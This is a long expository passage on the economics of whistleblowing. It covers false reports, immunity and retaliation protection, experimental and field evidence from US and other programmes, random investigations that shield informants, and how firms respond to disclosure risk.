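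In practice, accusing a whistleblower of fabrication would take a second trial. Buccirossi and colleagues extend the model to include one, and find that it favours honest employees. If each court is wrong 20% of the time, an honest employee has a 4% chance of paying the penalty, since both courts would have to err. A liar has a 64% chance, since both would have to be right.

False reports also weaken deterrence, because a firm that may have to pay a fine anyway has less reason to obey the law. With a fine of $10 million and the 20% error rates, a guilty firm expects to lose $8 million if its employee reports it. That is the full cost of breaking the law if employees report only guilty firms. If employees always report, an innocent firm also expects to lose $2 million, so breaking the law costs only $6 million more than obeying it, and a violation worth $7 million becomes profitable.

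In Givati's model in *A theory of whistleblower rewards*, false reports weaken deterrence because law-abiding firms may be fined too, so a greater risk of false reports can justify a larger reward. Suppose a firm that breaks the law has a 40% chance of paying a $10 million fine, and a law-abiding firm has a 5% chance of paying it because of a false report. Obeying the law then saves a firm $3.5 million on average. If the risk from false reports rises to 15%, it saves only $2.5 million. The legislature can restore the original difference by raising the reward until offenders have a 50% chance of paying. But the higher reward attracts still more false reports, and past some point no reward deters violations at an acceptable cost. The best reward is then zero, even though firms will break the law.

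Givati also compares rewards with police and investigators, whose work uses up real resources, whereas a reward only transfers money. Rewards are the better choice when the risk of false reports is small, and their social cost approaches zero as that risk does.

Neither model covers a law that offers immunity but no money. Immunity from trade secret suits should do little for someone who invents a violation, because that person has no real secret to reveal and little reason to fear such a suit. An employee with a grudge might still lie, as they could have before the immunity existed, and the laws on perjury and defamation would still apply.

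### Lying to keep a job

Anti-retaliation protection is more open to abuse, because a report can save the job of someone the employer was about to dismiss for other reasons. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested this with 600 participants at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, the computer formed groups of an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could gain 50 points at the bystander's expense by misbehaving. The employee then chose whether to report misbehaviour to the prosecutor, who saw the report but not what the employer had done. Any investigation revealed the truth, and a guilty employer lost 60 points. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then lost a wage of 40 points.

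Half of the employees, chosen at random each round, had low productivity. Employers could earn more by replacing them, and without protection they almost always did. These employees had a reason to make a false report if reporting guaranteed their jobs. Highly productive employees were safe unless they reported, and employers dismissed about 30% of those who did.

The researchers varied what an employee had to do to gain protection. In the table, the first number in each pair is for low-productivity employees and the second is for high-productivity employees, or for the employers matched with them.

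| When the employee is safe from dismissal | Reported real misbehaviour | Reported falsely | Reports that prosecutors investigated | Employers who misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 93% | 38% / 42% |
| After any report | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 65% | 39% / 56% |
| After a report that leads to an investigation | 90% / 81% | 72% / 27% | 79% | 31% / 56% |
| After an investigation that confirms the report | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 79% | 20% / 46% |
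| The same, but investigations miss 30% of misbehaviour | 86% / 76% | 22% / 17% | 73% | 32% / 65% |

Protection for any report substantially increased reporting of real misbehaviour, but it also more than tripled false reports by low-productivity employees. The probability of misbehaviour after a report fell from 71% to 58%, while the probability after silence hardly changed (20% and 18%). Prosecutors therefore learned less with protection. By the measure used above, reports and silences resolved roughly a seventh of their uncertainty, compared with roughly a quarter without protection.

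The prosecutors' response was sensible given their payoffs. They lost 20 points if they investigated an innocent employer, 10 if they investigated a guilty one, and 20 if they did nothing about a guilty one. Investigating was therefore worthwhile only if the probability of misbehaviour was at least two thirds, and protection had lowered that probability from just above two thirds to below it. Many prosecutors investigated anyway. They tended to be the people who gave away more money in a separate game, which suggests that they cared about the bystander's losses. But the share of reports investigated fell from 73% in the first ten rounds to 57% in the last ten.

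Employers who misbehaved were therefore less likely to be investigated, even though their employees were more likely to report them. Calculated from the combined averages, the chance of an investigation fell from about 75% to 64% when the employee had low productivity, and from about 66% to 60% when productivity was high. Employers misbehaved more often when productivity was high than when it was low (56% against 42%), contrary to the theory's prediction, though the difference was not statistically significant.

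In the invented example, an official who needs a probability of two thirds before acting would act on reports that are 69% reliable, but would stop if the false-report rate passed 3.3%. Immunity would still reduce the official's uncertainty until that rate reached 6%. At rates between 3.3% and 6%, immunity would therefore make the official better informed but less likely to act.

In the laboratory, protecting only employees whose reports proved true almost eliminated the incentive to lie, and true reports stayed common. Mechtenberg and colleagues still do not recommend the rule, because investigations in the experiment gave an instant answer, while a real whistleblower might wait years for a court to confirm the violation. They cite a German geriatric nurse who correctly reported her employer but lost in several courts before the European Court of Human Rights sided with her. Most existing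 laws protect anyone who reasonably believed there was a violation, even if there was none.

Buccirossi and colleagues make a different criticism, that liars in the experiment faced no penalty and firms could not retaliate while a case was going on. They expect more realistic assumptions to change the results. The false-report rates do look inflated, since accusing a stranger in a computer game has little real consequence. Even when no protection was available and a report could only put their jobs at risk, 14% to 23% of employees accused innocent employers. The prosecutors' reaction probably does carry over to real cases, since real officials also have limited time and learn from experience which tips are worth pursuing.

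Disclosure immunity does not offer a dishonest employee a secure job, so it should increase lying much less than protection from dismissal does. A statute that combines the two would restore the incentive to lie for job security.

### Honest mistakes

The employees in these models and in the experiment knew whether the firm had broken the law. Most insiders only have a suspicion, and making reporting easier or less risky encourages people with weaker suspicions to report.

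Suppose an insider values stopping a real violation at $400,000 and gets nothing from reporting an imaginary one. In the earlier example, reporting cost $320,000 before immunity and $200,000 after it. An insider who is sure there is a violation reports in both cases. An unsure insider reports only if the probability of a violation, multiplied by $400,000, exceeds the cost, which means the probability must be above 80% before immunity and above 50% after it. Because immunity leads less certain insiders to report, the average report is less likely to be right, even though nobody lies.

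A larger reward works in the same way. In the model of Nan and colleagues, it leads insiders with less useful information to report, so the regulator learns less from each report and more from silence. If even people with weak evidence would speak up, a regulator that hears nothing can more safely spend its time elsewhere. Nan and colleagues argue that earlier work had largely ignored the value of silence, though it is central to choosing the right reward.

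Penalties for fabrication do little to prevent honest mistakes, because people who are sincerely wrong do not expect to be punished. The penalties may deter people who realise they might be wrong, but they may also deter colleagues whose evidence is just as uncertain and who happen to be right. Buccirossi and colleagues quote a related warning from the legal scholar Amanda Rose. She thinks outright fabrications are unlikely in the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme, because people submit tips under penalty of perjury, but that a large reward could lead them "to view honest conduct as suspicious."

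Mistakes are especially likely when each insider sees only part of a system. Suppose an engineer at a software vendor finds that a hiring model gives older applicants lower scores. The engineer may not know that another team corrects the scores before customers see them, or that no customer has switched the feature on, and could then sincerely but wrongly report age discrimination. Insiders can also miss real violations when two components look harmless separately but discriminate in combination. Divided knowledge can therefore both raise $f$ and lower $q$, and immunity doesn't correct either effect.

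A second report adds less if it relies on the same evidence as the first. With the rates assumed after immunity, one report makes a violation 69% likely and two independent reports make it 98% likely. But if both insiders relied on the same misleading chart, the second report leaves the probability at 69%.

There is an argument that better incentives improve the quality of reports. In the model of Banerjee, Hu and Kim (2024), in *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication*, an employee can work harder to collect evidence before leaking it, and the payment rises with that effort. Doubling the payment rate doubles the effort and halves the typical error in the leak. Their result differs from that of Nan and colleagues because it concerns how well one employee documents a leak, whereas Nan and colleagues are concerned with which employees come forward. Both effects could occur together. (Banerjee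 and colleagues also find that stronger incentives can lead managers to mislead their own staff.)

Unlike rewards, disclosure immunity makes it easier for an official to check an insider's report. An insider who fears a trade secret suit may describe a problem in general terms and withhold the documents. With immunity, the insider can lawfully hand over test results and internal messages. Honest mistakes then do less harm, because the official can find them by reading the documents instead of conducting a long investigation. This benefit seems plausible, but none of these studies tests it.

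### Evidence from American programmes

In three field studies, making reporting easier or better paid brought in extra reports that led to results. This suggests that such changes don't mainly attract bad reports, though the studies leave some room for doubt.

Dey and colleagues examined 5,138 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. During that time, rulings by three appeals courts made such suits more rewarding in their own regions, so the researchers could compare courts there with courts elsewhere. Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits after the rulings. The Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer, which the researchers take as a sign of merit because the department can dismiss weak claims quickly. The share of cases the department joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%.

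These increases are small, but the share of cases that settle would have fallen if all the extra suits had been worthless. For example, if 30% of cases normally settle, the share would have dropped to about 28%.

The rulings could have changed the outcomes of cases even if the quality of the reports stayed the same. In 1994 the appeals court for the western states held that the Justice Department could influence a settlement only in cases it had joined. Dey and colleagues note that this may have led the department to join more cases to prevent collusive settlements. The other two rulings allowed larger damages and penalties, which may have made defendants more willing to settle. The Act also keeps some poor claims from being counted, because a whistleblower has to file a lawsuit and cannot copy an earlier one or rely on information that is already public.

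Fewer than 30% of all the suits ended in a settlement, and Dey and colleagues infer from this that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. The false-report rate is the share of law-abiding firms that are reported, so it can be low even when most reports are false. Suppose 30% of reports are true and insiders report 36% of violations. The false-report rate is then about 9% if one firm in ten breaks the law, and below 1% if one firm in a hundred does.

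Other official counts are also poor guides to how many reports are true. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. But these cases were complaints about retaliation, and an employee who reported a real violation can still fail to prove retaliation. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives few awards, but it pays only when a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, so a true report of a smaller fraud earns nothing.

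The rise in workplace safety complaints after increases in unemployment insurance is a closer parallel to immunity, since nobody paid the workers to complain. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that the insurance increases also led to more recorded violations and penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints must have been true. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. An outsider cannot tell from these totals whether the average complaint became better or worse, because an inspector who makes more visits will find more violations even if a larger share of the visits are wasted.

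The best evidence on the quality of additional tips comes from *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025). OSHA issued press releases about safety violations only when the fine exceeded a cutoff, so Heese and Leonelli could use records of more than a million tips to compare areas that had a press release with areas that had a violation but no publicity. After a release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%, inspections by 14%, and violations and penalties by 21%. Violations rose by more than tips did, which suggests that the additional tips were no worse than the usual ones. Injuries also fell over the next two years.

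The press releases may have improved the quality of tips as well as increasing their number, because they described what counts as a violation. Employees could compare their own workplace with the one in the news, which would reduce honest mistakes. Press releases also cost a regulator very little. Their effect on the number of tips wore off after about six months.

After these results, it is hard to believe that easier reporting mostly produces uninformative reports. But the evidence comes from billing fraud and unsafe workplaces, where one employee can often see the whole violation, such as a machine with no guard. An engineer who suspects that a hiring model discriminates may need data on thousands of applicants to find out, and perhaps only a colleague in another department has that data.

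## Retaliation the law cannot stop, and investigations that hide the informant

Disclosure immunity stops an employer from suing an insider, but a manager can still pass the insider over for promotion, leave them out of meetings or give them a lukewarm reference. Anti-retaliation laws prohibit some of this, but a missed promotion has many possible explanations, and the insider may be unable to prove the real one. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, mention officials whose colleagues shun them, whistleblowers whose employers sue them for defamation, and police officers who fear that colleagues will be slow to help them in danger. They also cite a finding by Miceli and colleagues that US federal employees reported more retaliation in 1992 than in 1980, although the laws protecting them had become stricter.

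An employer has to know whom to punish before it can retaliate, and finding out is easiest when few people knew the secret. Those were also the cases where immunity seemed most valuable in the earlier arithmetic. If only one engineer ran a bias test on a hiring model and an official later asks about it, the firm can work out who talked. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's main example is a pair of police officers on patrol, where only one can have seen what the other did. A firm's outside accountant is in a similar position.

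Their model shows how a regulator might still get information from such people. The regulator has to investigate some firms that nobody has accused, so that an investigation does not prove that somebody talked.

### The order of moves

The model has a regulator, a firm and one insider, who act in this order:

1. The regulator commits to two investigation rates, $\sigma_1$ for firms that the insider reports and $\sigma_0$ for firms that the insider does not report.
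2. The firm decides whether to break the law and tells the insider how severely it will retaliate if there is an investigation.
3. The insider sees what the firm has done and tells the regulator either that there is a violation or that there is none.
4. The regulator investigates or doesn't, at the rates it announced, and the firm carries out any threat that applies.

The firm never sees the insider's message, only whether an investigation takes place, so its threat can depend only on that.

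If insiders always told the truth, the regulator could investigate every firm they reported and no others. But a firm facing that policy knows that any investigation must have resulted from an insider's report. It can keep the insider quiet by threatening ruinous retaliation, and because no investigation follows, the firm never has to carry out the threat.

A firm loses more by making threats when the regulator also investigates some unreported firms. It will sometimes be investigated even though the insider kept quiet, and it must then carry out its threat, at a loss to itself, against someone who did what it wanted.

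### When silencing the insider pays

Let $D$ now be the cost of an investigation to a firm that has broken the law, and $k$ the cost to the firm of retaliation severe enough to keep the insider quiet. If the firm makes no threat, the insider reports and the firm expects to lose $\sigma_1 D$. If it silences the insider, an investigation is less likely but costs more when it comes, and the expected loss is $\sigma_0(D+k)$. Silencing is cheaper when

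$$\sigma_0(D+k) < \sigma_1 D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0} > 1 + \frac{k}{D}$$

Suppose $D$ is \$100,000 and $k$ is \$300,000, so the limit on the ratio is 4. A regulator that investigates 80% of reported firms and 2% of the rest has a ratio of 40. A report would then have an expected cost to the firm of \$80,000, while silencing the insider would cost only 2% of \$400,000, or \$8,000, so the insider says nothing. If the regulator instead investigates 25% of unreported firms, the ratio falls to 3.2 and the expected cost of silencing rises to \$100,000, so the firm is better off letting the insider report.

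This matches the condition that Chassang and Padró i Miquel derive, except that their $k$ can change with the ratio. Let $v_1$ be the value of an investigation to an insider who reported, $v_0$ its value to one who kept quiet, and $t$ the harm that the firm threatens. The insider keeps quiet if

$$\sigma_1(v_1 - t) < \sigma_0(v_0 - t)$$

If $v_1$ and $v_0$ are equal, any threat larger than their shared value works at any rates, so $k$ is constant. If the insider gains more from an investigation after reporting, perhaps because of a reward, the necessary threat is larger but shrinks as the ratio rises. The figures in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's plotted example imply a limit of about 9.7.

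They assume that if there is an investigation, an insider who told the truth ends up at least as well off as one who didn't. A lawsuit over the disclosure could make this false, because only an insider who had reported would be sued. Immunity restores the assumption. Suppose an investigation is worth 300 to the insider, but without immunity, an insider whose report leads to one expects to lose 150 in a lawsuit. Suppose the firm must spend a dollar to inflict each dollar of harm on the insider. In every case below, letting the insider report costs the firm 80.

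| Investigation rates | Threat needed without immunity | Cost of silencing without immunity | Threat needed with immunity | Cost of silencing with immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 2% | 146 | 5 | 300 | 8 |
| 80% and 25% | 82 | 45 | 300 | 100 |

In this example, silencing the insider costs more than 80 only when the insider has immunity and the regulator also investigates many unreported firms, so neither measure works alone.

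### Investigating firms that nobody accused

Investigating firms that nobody has reported helps hide the informant, but it is expensive. If 900 of 1,000 firms obey the law and nobody reports them, investigating 25% of those 900 means 225 investigations that find nothing, compared with 18 at a rate of 2%.

The regulator can save money by lowering both rates. Suppose breaking the law is worth 60 to a firm. Rates of 60% and 15% are then just enough to deter it, since it expects to lose 60 whether or not it silences the insider. If the regulator investigated every accused firm, it would have to investigate 25% of the others to keep the ratio at 4, which would mean 225 needless investigations. At the lower rates it carries out only 135, but it leaves 40% of accused firms alone. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that the best policy generally leaves some accused firms uninvestigated.

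The example so far assumes that an investigation costs a law-abiding firm nothing. In practice, investigations take up staff time and may alarm customers, and these costs can grow large enough to remove the firm's reason to obey the law. Suppose an investigation costs an honest firm 40, and the regulator investigates 80% of reported firms and 25% of unreported ones. Obeying the law then costs the firm 10 on average. Breaking it brings in 60 and costs 80, a net loss of 20, so the firm obeys. If the regulator raises the rate for unreported firms to 60%, obeying costs 24, which is more than the 20 the firm loses by breaking the law, so it breaks the law.

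A regulator is unlikely to know any of these amounts. As a rule of thumb, Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore suggest lowering the ratio until insiders start to complain, then raising both rates in proportion until complaints fall to an acceptable level. In the example, the regulator might start by investigating 16% of reported firms and 5% of the rest. That ratio, 3.2, is low enough for insiders to talk, but an expected loss of 16 won't deter a firm that gains 60. Raising the rates to 64% and 20% keeps the ratio the same, so insiders are still free to talk, but complaints about the firm stop because it now obeys the law.

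Raising only the investigation rate for reported firms would also stop complaints, but because firms would silence insiders. With rates of 64% for reported firms and 5% for unreported ones, a firm can silence the insider at a cost of 20 and continue its misconduct.

### What changes in complaints reveal

The earlier calculation of what silence means took the true-report rate as given, but here the firm influences that rate, so silence may mean that threats are working. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, at any single pair of rates, a given number of complaints is consistent with any amount of wrongdoing, from none to universal. Fear of reprisals can make reports uninformative, as on eBay, where a 2002 study they cite found that 99.1% of feedback was positive.

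Changing the rates in proportion does produce information. For given conduct by the firm, both the threat it chooses and the insider's reply depend only on the ratio. If the ratio stays the same and the number of complaints changes, some firms must have changed their conduct. Let $C$ be the share of firms that break the law and $M$ the share that insiders report. Then

$$C_{\text{low rates}} - C_{\text{high rates}} \ge |M_{\text{low rates}} - M_{\text{high rates}}|$$

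Suppose insiders report 30% of firms when the rates are 20% and 5%, but only 12% when the rates are 60% and 15%. At least 18% of firms must then have stopped breaking the law, so at least 18% were offenders before and at least 18% are honest now. The bound holds even if some reports are lies, but it is loose, since up to 82% of firms could still be offenders.

If the ratio changes too, complaints can fall while wrongdoing rises. Chassang and Padró i Miquel construct a case in which complaints drop from 70% of firms to 30% and wrongdoing rises from zero to 30%. Some insiders stop lying about honest firms, while other firms start breaking the law because honesty no longer spares them from investigation.

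For a short time after a policy change, insiders have adjusted but firms have not. If the regulator raises only the investigation rate for unreported firms, threats that were just large enough to silence insiders may no longer work. The increase in reports is then a minimum estimate of how much wrongdoing had gone unreported, provided that no insider is malicious.

### Malicious insiders

That proviso matters because cover also protects liars. Some insiders would enjoy seeing an honest employer investigated, and an honest firm may use threats to keep them quiet. If an investigation costs an honest firm 40 and retaliation costs it 300, threats are worthwhile when the ratio exceeds 1 + 300/40, or 8.5. For a guilty firm, the threshold is 4.

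| Ratio of investigation rates | Truthful insiders at guilty firms | Malicious insiders at honest firms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8.5 | Silent | Silent |
| Between 4 and 8.5 | Silent | Report |
| Below 4 | Report | Report |

The middle row is the worst because every report that reaches the regulator is false. Guilty firms have more to lose from an investigation, so they suppress true reports at ratios where honest firms tolerate false ones. A regulator that gradually starts to investigate unreported firms could pass through this range and wrongly conclude that giving informants cover attracts only false reports.

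The regulator can try to estimate the share of malicious insiders by raising the investigation rate only for reported firms. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that any resulting increase in reports, before firms have adjusted, is a minimum estimate of that share, as long as nothing leaks about who said what. The change gives no extra cover to people who want to report real wrongdoing, but it gives people who want to cause an investigation a better chance of succeeding.

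### Keeping to the announced rates

The model relies on the regulator doing what it announced, although the regulator has good reasons not to. Once the promise of random investigations has persuaded insiders to talk, each investigation of an unaccused firm looks like a waste of money. Leaving accused firms alone looks worse, as if officials were protecting them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel say that a regulator worried about this could investigate every accused firm and adjust only how often it investigates the others.

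A concern for its reputation might keep the regulator to its rates. The alternative they propose is to add the randomness when the complaint is recorded. The insider privately chooses between two lotteries, one that records an accusation 80% of the time and one that does so 25% of the time. Officials then investigate every recorded accusation. Nobody who reads the file, including an official who might leak it, can tell which lottery the insider chose, but the total number of accusations is still easy to estimate. If the files show accusations against 36% of firms, the share that insiders meant to accuse is

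$$\frac{0.36 - 0.25}{0.80 - 0.25} = 0.20$$

The firm makes its threat privately, because a public one would be incriminating. It must also be willing and able to retaliate after an investigation, so the insider has less to fear if the investigation removes the managers who made the threat. A firm could instead pay for silence, but it would have to pay whenever the insider complied, whereas it rarely has to carry out a threat that works.

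Random investigations do not hide the informant if inspectors behave differently after a tip, for example by going straight to the right filing cabinet. The International Labour Organization's (ILO) 1947 treaty, the *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce*, requires labour inspectors to keep the source of a complaint confidential and to give the employer no hint that a complaint prompted the visit. In its training module *The inspection visit*, the ILO distinguishes routine visits from those that follow complaints or accidents, and advises that visits should generally be unannounced. Without routine visits, keeping quiet about complaints would achieve little, because every employer would know why the inspector had come.

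### Evidence that cover brings out reports

A change in British accounting supervision fits the model. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated a company's accounts only after a credible complaint. It then began to examine 180 to 270 companies a year whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. A company's own auditor is often best placed to complain about its accounts, but under the old system the auditor would have been the obvious suspect and might have lost the client. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this only a suggestive anecdote. European countries were adopting common accounting standards at the same time, which could also have led to more complaints.

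In the model, random audits and tips are complements. The regulator learns from tips which firms deserve attention, and random audits make it safe for informants to send them. A regulator that cuts routine inspections to save money may therefore receive far fewer tips as well, and could easily mistake the drop for better compliance.

The best evidence comes from *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), for which Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed 2,245 workers at two Bangladeshi garment factories by phone. They asked the workers whether their supervisors had threatened or harassed them. For some workers, chosen at random, the system recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. A supervisor who saw a leaked complaint therefore could not be sure that the worker had made it. The table gives the results, with the team figures estimated from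 the surveys that used this method.

| | Workers who reported it when asked directly | Increase with automatic complaints | Teams with at least one victim | Share of those teams with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 72% | 17% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | 25% | 14% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | 40% | 8% |

These increases are in the reports workers intended to make, after correcting for the automatic ones. Nobody checked whether individual reports were true, so some of the increase could be false accusations. In the laboratory experiments in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2024), the same method also produced more information than direct questions did, and false accusations biased the estimates slightly but persistently. Neither study tested whether engineers or accountants would reveal a firm's secrets to a regulator, though they would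 have a similar fear of being identified.

An older method asks respondents to roll a die in private and say "yes" if it lands on certain numbers, regardless of the truth. Frightened people can ignore the die and always say "no". If enough of them do, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. With automatic recording, respondents can't undo the randomness.

### Anonymity and safety in numbers

Unlike random investigation, which hides whether anyone reported at all, anonymity hides only the informant's identity. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires public companies to have anonymous reporting channels, but according to Chassang and Padró i Miquel, studies by Kaplan and colleagues found that stronger guarantees of anonymity did little to make people more willing to report. In Bangladesh, Boudreau and colleagues left the names of the supervisor and the production team out of some workers' records. This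 did not significantly increase reporting, and it made it impossible to tell how many managers were responsible. The company needed that number to decide whether to dismiss a few managers or change how it managed all of them.

Anonymity should work better when many insiders have the same information. If a firm can't tell which of ten insiders reported, it has to threaten all ten. In the simple model, this raises the cost of retaliation from $k$ to $10k$ and the limit on the ratio from 4 to 31, so investigating 3% of unreported firms would give enough cover, compared with at least 20% for a single insider. This assumes that punishing ten people costs ten times as much as punishing one, but a firm can sometimes punish a whole group for much less by closing a team or cancelling its project. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite evidence that Kenyan communities did not report corruption in a World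 Bank programme because they feared losing later projects.

Insiders can also protect one another by reporting together. Callisto, a system that several universities have adopted, holds a student's allegation of sexual assault until another student names the same person, so nobody has to go first. The American Economic Association's *Breaking the silence* (2020) describes a drawback that Frances Xu Lee and Wing Suen see in this. In their model, a real victim has reason to think there are other victims and speaks early to encourage them, while a liar has no such expectation and prefers to wait. Speaking first therefore makes an accuser more credible. Sealed reports remove that signal, so two of them are less convincing than two open ones.

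Waiting for a second accuser also fails when only one person has something to report. In the garment factories, for each kind of mistreatment, at least 83% of the teams with any victim had only one. A whole team may know the same fact about a product, so this problem should be smaller for a biased hiring model, unless only one person ran the test.

Combining accusations can change how offenders behave. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) models an offender with several opportunities to commit crimes, each with its own witness who risks retaliation. If punishment is severe and a court convicts whenever it is likely enough that the defendant committed at least one of the crimes, the offender avoids committing many. But crimes become more frequent overall, and the witnesses' reports become less informative. A witness who has seen one crime has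 reason to think that the others saw none and will not back up the accusation.

Group reporting does not remove the need for random investigations either. Chassang and Padró i Miquel extend their model to several insiders, with an investigation rate that can rise with the number of complaints. If the rate is zero when nobody complains, the firm can still silence all of them at no cost.

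## How firms respond to the risk of disclosure

A firm that cannot silence its insiders can stop breaking the law, or publish the bad news before somebody else does. It can also arrange its business so that few employees know anything worth reporting, which may leave outsiders no better informed than before.

### When breaking the law stops paying

In the standard economics of crime, a firm breaks the law if its gain, $G$, is larger than the sanction, $S$, multiplied by the probability of detection, $d$:

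$$G > d \times S$$

Insiders affect the probability of detection. If outsiders discover a violation by themselves with probability $o$, and insiders report it with probability $q$, the violation stays hidden only when both fail, so

$$d = 1 - (1-o)(1-q)$$

Suppose a violation would bring in $5 million, the sanction is $10 million and outsiders detect 10% of violations. Without insiders, the firm expects to lose $1 million. If insiders report 36% of violations, as they did before immunity in the earlier example, detection rises to 42.4% and the expected loss to $4.24 million, so the violation is still profitable. If immunity raises the reporting rate to 60%, detection rises to 64% and the expected loss to $6.4 million, so the firm does better by obeying the law.

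The break-even reporting rate in this example is about 44%. Immunity changes the behavior only of firms that would gain between $4.24 million and $6.4 million by breaking the law. Firms with less to gain were already obeying the law, and firms with more to gain still break it.

The calculation assumes that officials can prove every true report. If they can prove only 70% of them, a reporting rate of 60% has the same effect as one of 42%, detection falls to 47.8%, and the violation becomes slightly profitable again. Being able to prove a report may matter as much as willingness to speak, which is one reason to let insiders hand over documents. Oz Shy's *Whistleblowers and Product Safety* (2025) makes a similar point with a model of manufacturers that cut costs in ways only their workers can see. The possibility of a whistleblower discourages such cost-cutting if the regulator responds to a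 report by forcing the manufacturer to remake the product.

Insiders' reports may also raise the sanction. ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reports that penalties on firms were $30.5 million in enforcement cases with a whistleblower and $8.7 million in those without, while prison sentences were 41.9 and 22.5 months respectively. The researchers could not tell whether officials had used the whistleblowers' information, and worse offences may attract more whistleblowers. But even a smaller effect could deter a violation. If the sanction in the example were $15 million after an insider's report and $10 million otherwise, the expected loss would be about $6 million at the lower reporting rate, and the violation would be unprofitable even without immunity.

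Exposure costs a firm more than the official penalty. Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010), in *Whistle-Blowing*, found that share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market in the five days around a public allegation by an employee, and by 7.3% when the allegation was that managers had manipulated earnings. But shareholders bear most of that loss, and the manager who decides whether to break the law may own few shares.

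### Volunteering bad news

A firm that expects an insider to reveal a problem might prefer to reveal it first. Its decision depends on how outsiders would interpret its silence.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that a firm with information about its product generally cannot gain by withholding it. Suppose every firm has a safety score for its product between 0 and 100, which it can publish or withhold but cannot fake. If nobody published, buyers would assume an average score of 50, so every firm above 50 would publish. Buyers would then realise that the silent firms average only 25, so every firm above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the firm with the worst score has no reason to publish. Buyers therefore assume that any silent firm has the worst score, and insiders have nothing to reveal.

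In 1985 Ronald Dye pointed out that firms can withhold bad results when outsiders cannot tell whether they have any results at all. Suppose product scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 75 firms in 100 have tested their products, but buyers don't know which. The 25 untested firms have to stay silent, and their products would score 50 on average. The 25 tested firms that score below 33 also stay silent, and their average is about 17, so the silent firms as a group average about 33. A tested firm with a score of 20 does better by staying silent, because buyers then value its product at the group's average.

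Insiders weaken the excuse that the firm never ran the test, because they know whether it did. If an insider reveals a withheld score 60% of the time, the number of bad scores that stay hidden falls from 25 to 12. But firms also volunteer fewer scores. Buyers are more reassured by a firm's silence when no insider has contradicted it, so they value a silent firm at 40, and firms with scores between 33 and 40 stop publishing.

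In this example, immunity leads firms to volunteer more information only if exposure also brings a penalty for concealment, such as a fine or a loss of trust, on top of the harm from the bad score itself. If that penalty is equivalent to losing 20 points, only firms scoring below 14 withhold their scores, and about four bad scores in 100 stay hidden.

American companies published more after the Dodd-Frank Act introduced rewards for whistleblowers. In *Regulatory Changes and Quality of Corporate Disclosure*, Jun used more than 10,000 annual observations of US firms from 2007 to 2014. Managers issued earnings forecasts earlier and more often after the Act, though the forecasts became slightly less precise. The gap between the buying and selling prices of the firms' shares also narrowed, which usually means that some traders have less of an information advantage over others. The early part of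 the period includes the financial crisis, so a return to normal conditions could explain some of the change. Earnings forecasts are also much less damaging to publish than evidence of a faulty product.

### Telling staff less

The possibility of leaks can also change what managers tell their employees. Banerjee and colleagues work out how a manager would react, using the same model that linked better pay to better-documented leaks.

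The manager has \$1 of the firm's cash, and decides how much to invest in a project and how much to divert for private benefit. The project produces a cash flow, $\omega$, which on average equals the amount invested. The manager sees the cash flow and describes it to an employee, perhaps with some exaggeration. The employee then takes an action, $a$, that works best when it matches the true cash flow, such as deciding how much stock to order. The employee can also leak the manager's message to investors, with some error. The firm ends up being worth

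$$V = \omega - \beta(a-\omega)^2$$

The second term is the loss when the employee acts on wrong information, and $\beta$ measures how much such coordination matters to the firm.

The manager's pay depends on the share price. If the employee has a stronger incentive to leak accurately, investors give the leak more weight. Diverting cash then lowers the share price more, so the manager diverts less. But a flattering message to the employee also raises the share price more, so the manager exaggerates more. The employee knows the manager is exaggerating but cannot tell by how much, because the manager's personal cost of exaggerating is private. The employee therefore makes bigger mistakes in interpreting the message.

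Whether stronger incentives raise the firm's value can depend on $\beta$. Suppose they raise the average cash flow from 90 to 100, but also raise the employee's typical error from 2 to 8. The firm's value then rises from 89.6 to 93.6 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but falls from 88 to 68 if $\beta$ is 0.5.

When coordination matters enough, the firm's value first rises and then falls as the incentive grows. It rises at first because even a small incentive brings some benefit from reduced misconduct, while small distortions do little harm, since the loss depends on the square of the error. Investors become better informed throughout, even when the firm's value falls.

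Requiring more accurate public disclosure avoids the problem in this model. Investors then rely less on leaks, so the manager invests more and exaggerates less. Banerjee and colleagues also consider a manager who can exaggerate in public. In that case, stronger whistleblower incentives make public statements more accurate, because investors rely on them less and the manager gains less by inflating them. The manager's private messages to staff still become less accurate.

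Immunity could have the same side effect as a reward. In the model, the employee's effort depends on the payment divided by the cost of collecting and leaking evidence, so halving the cost has the same effect as doubling the payment. If fear of a lawsuit is part of that cost, immunity makes leaks more accurate and gives the manager more reason to mislead. (Without any payment, the model's employee would never leak, and immunity would change nothing. That is hard to square with the evidence on moral motives.)

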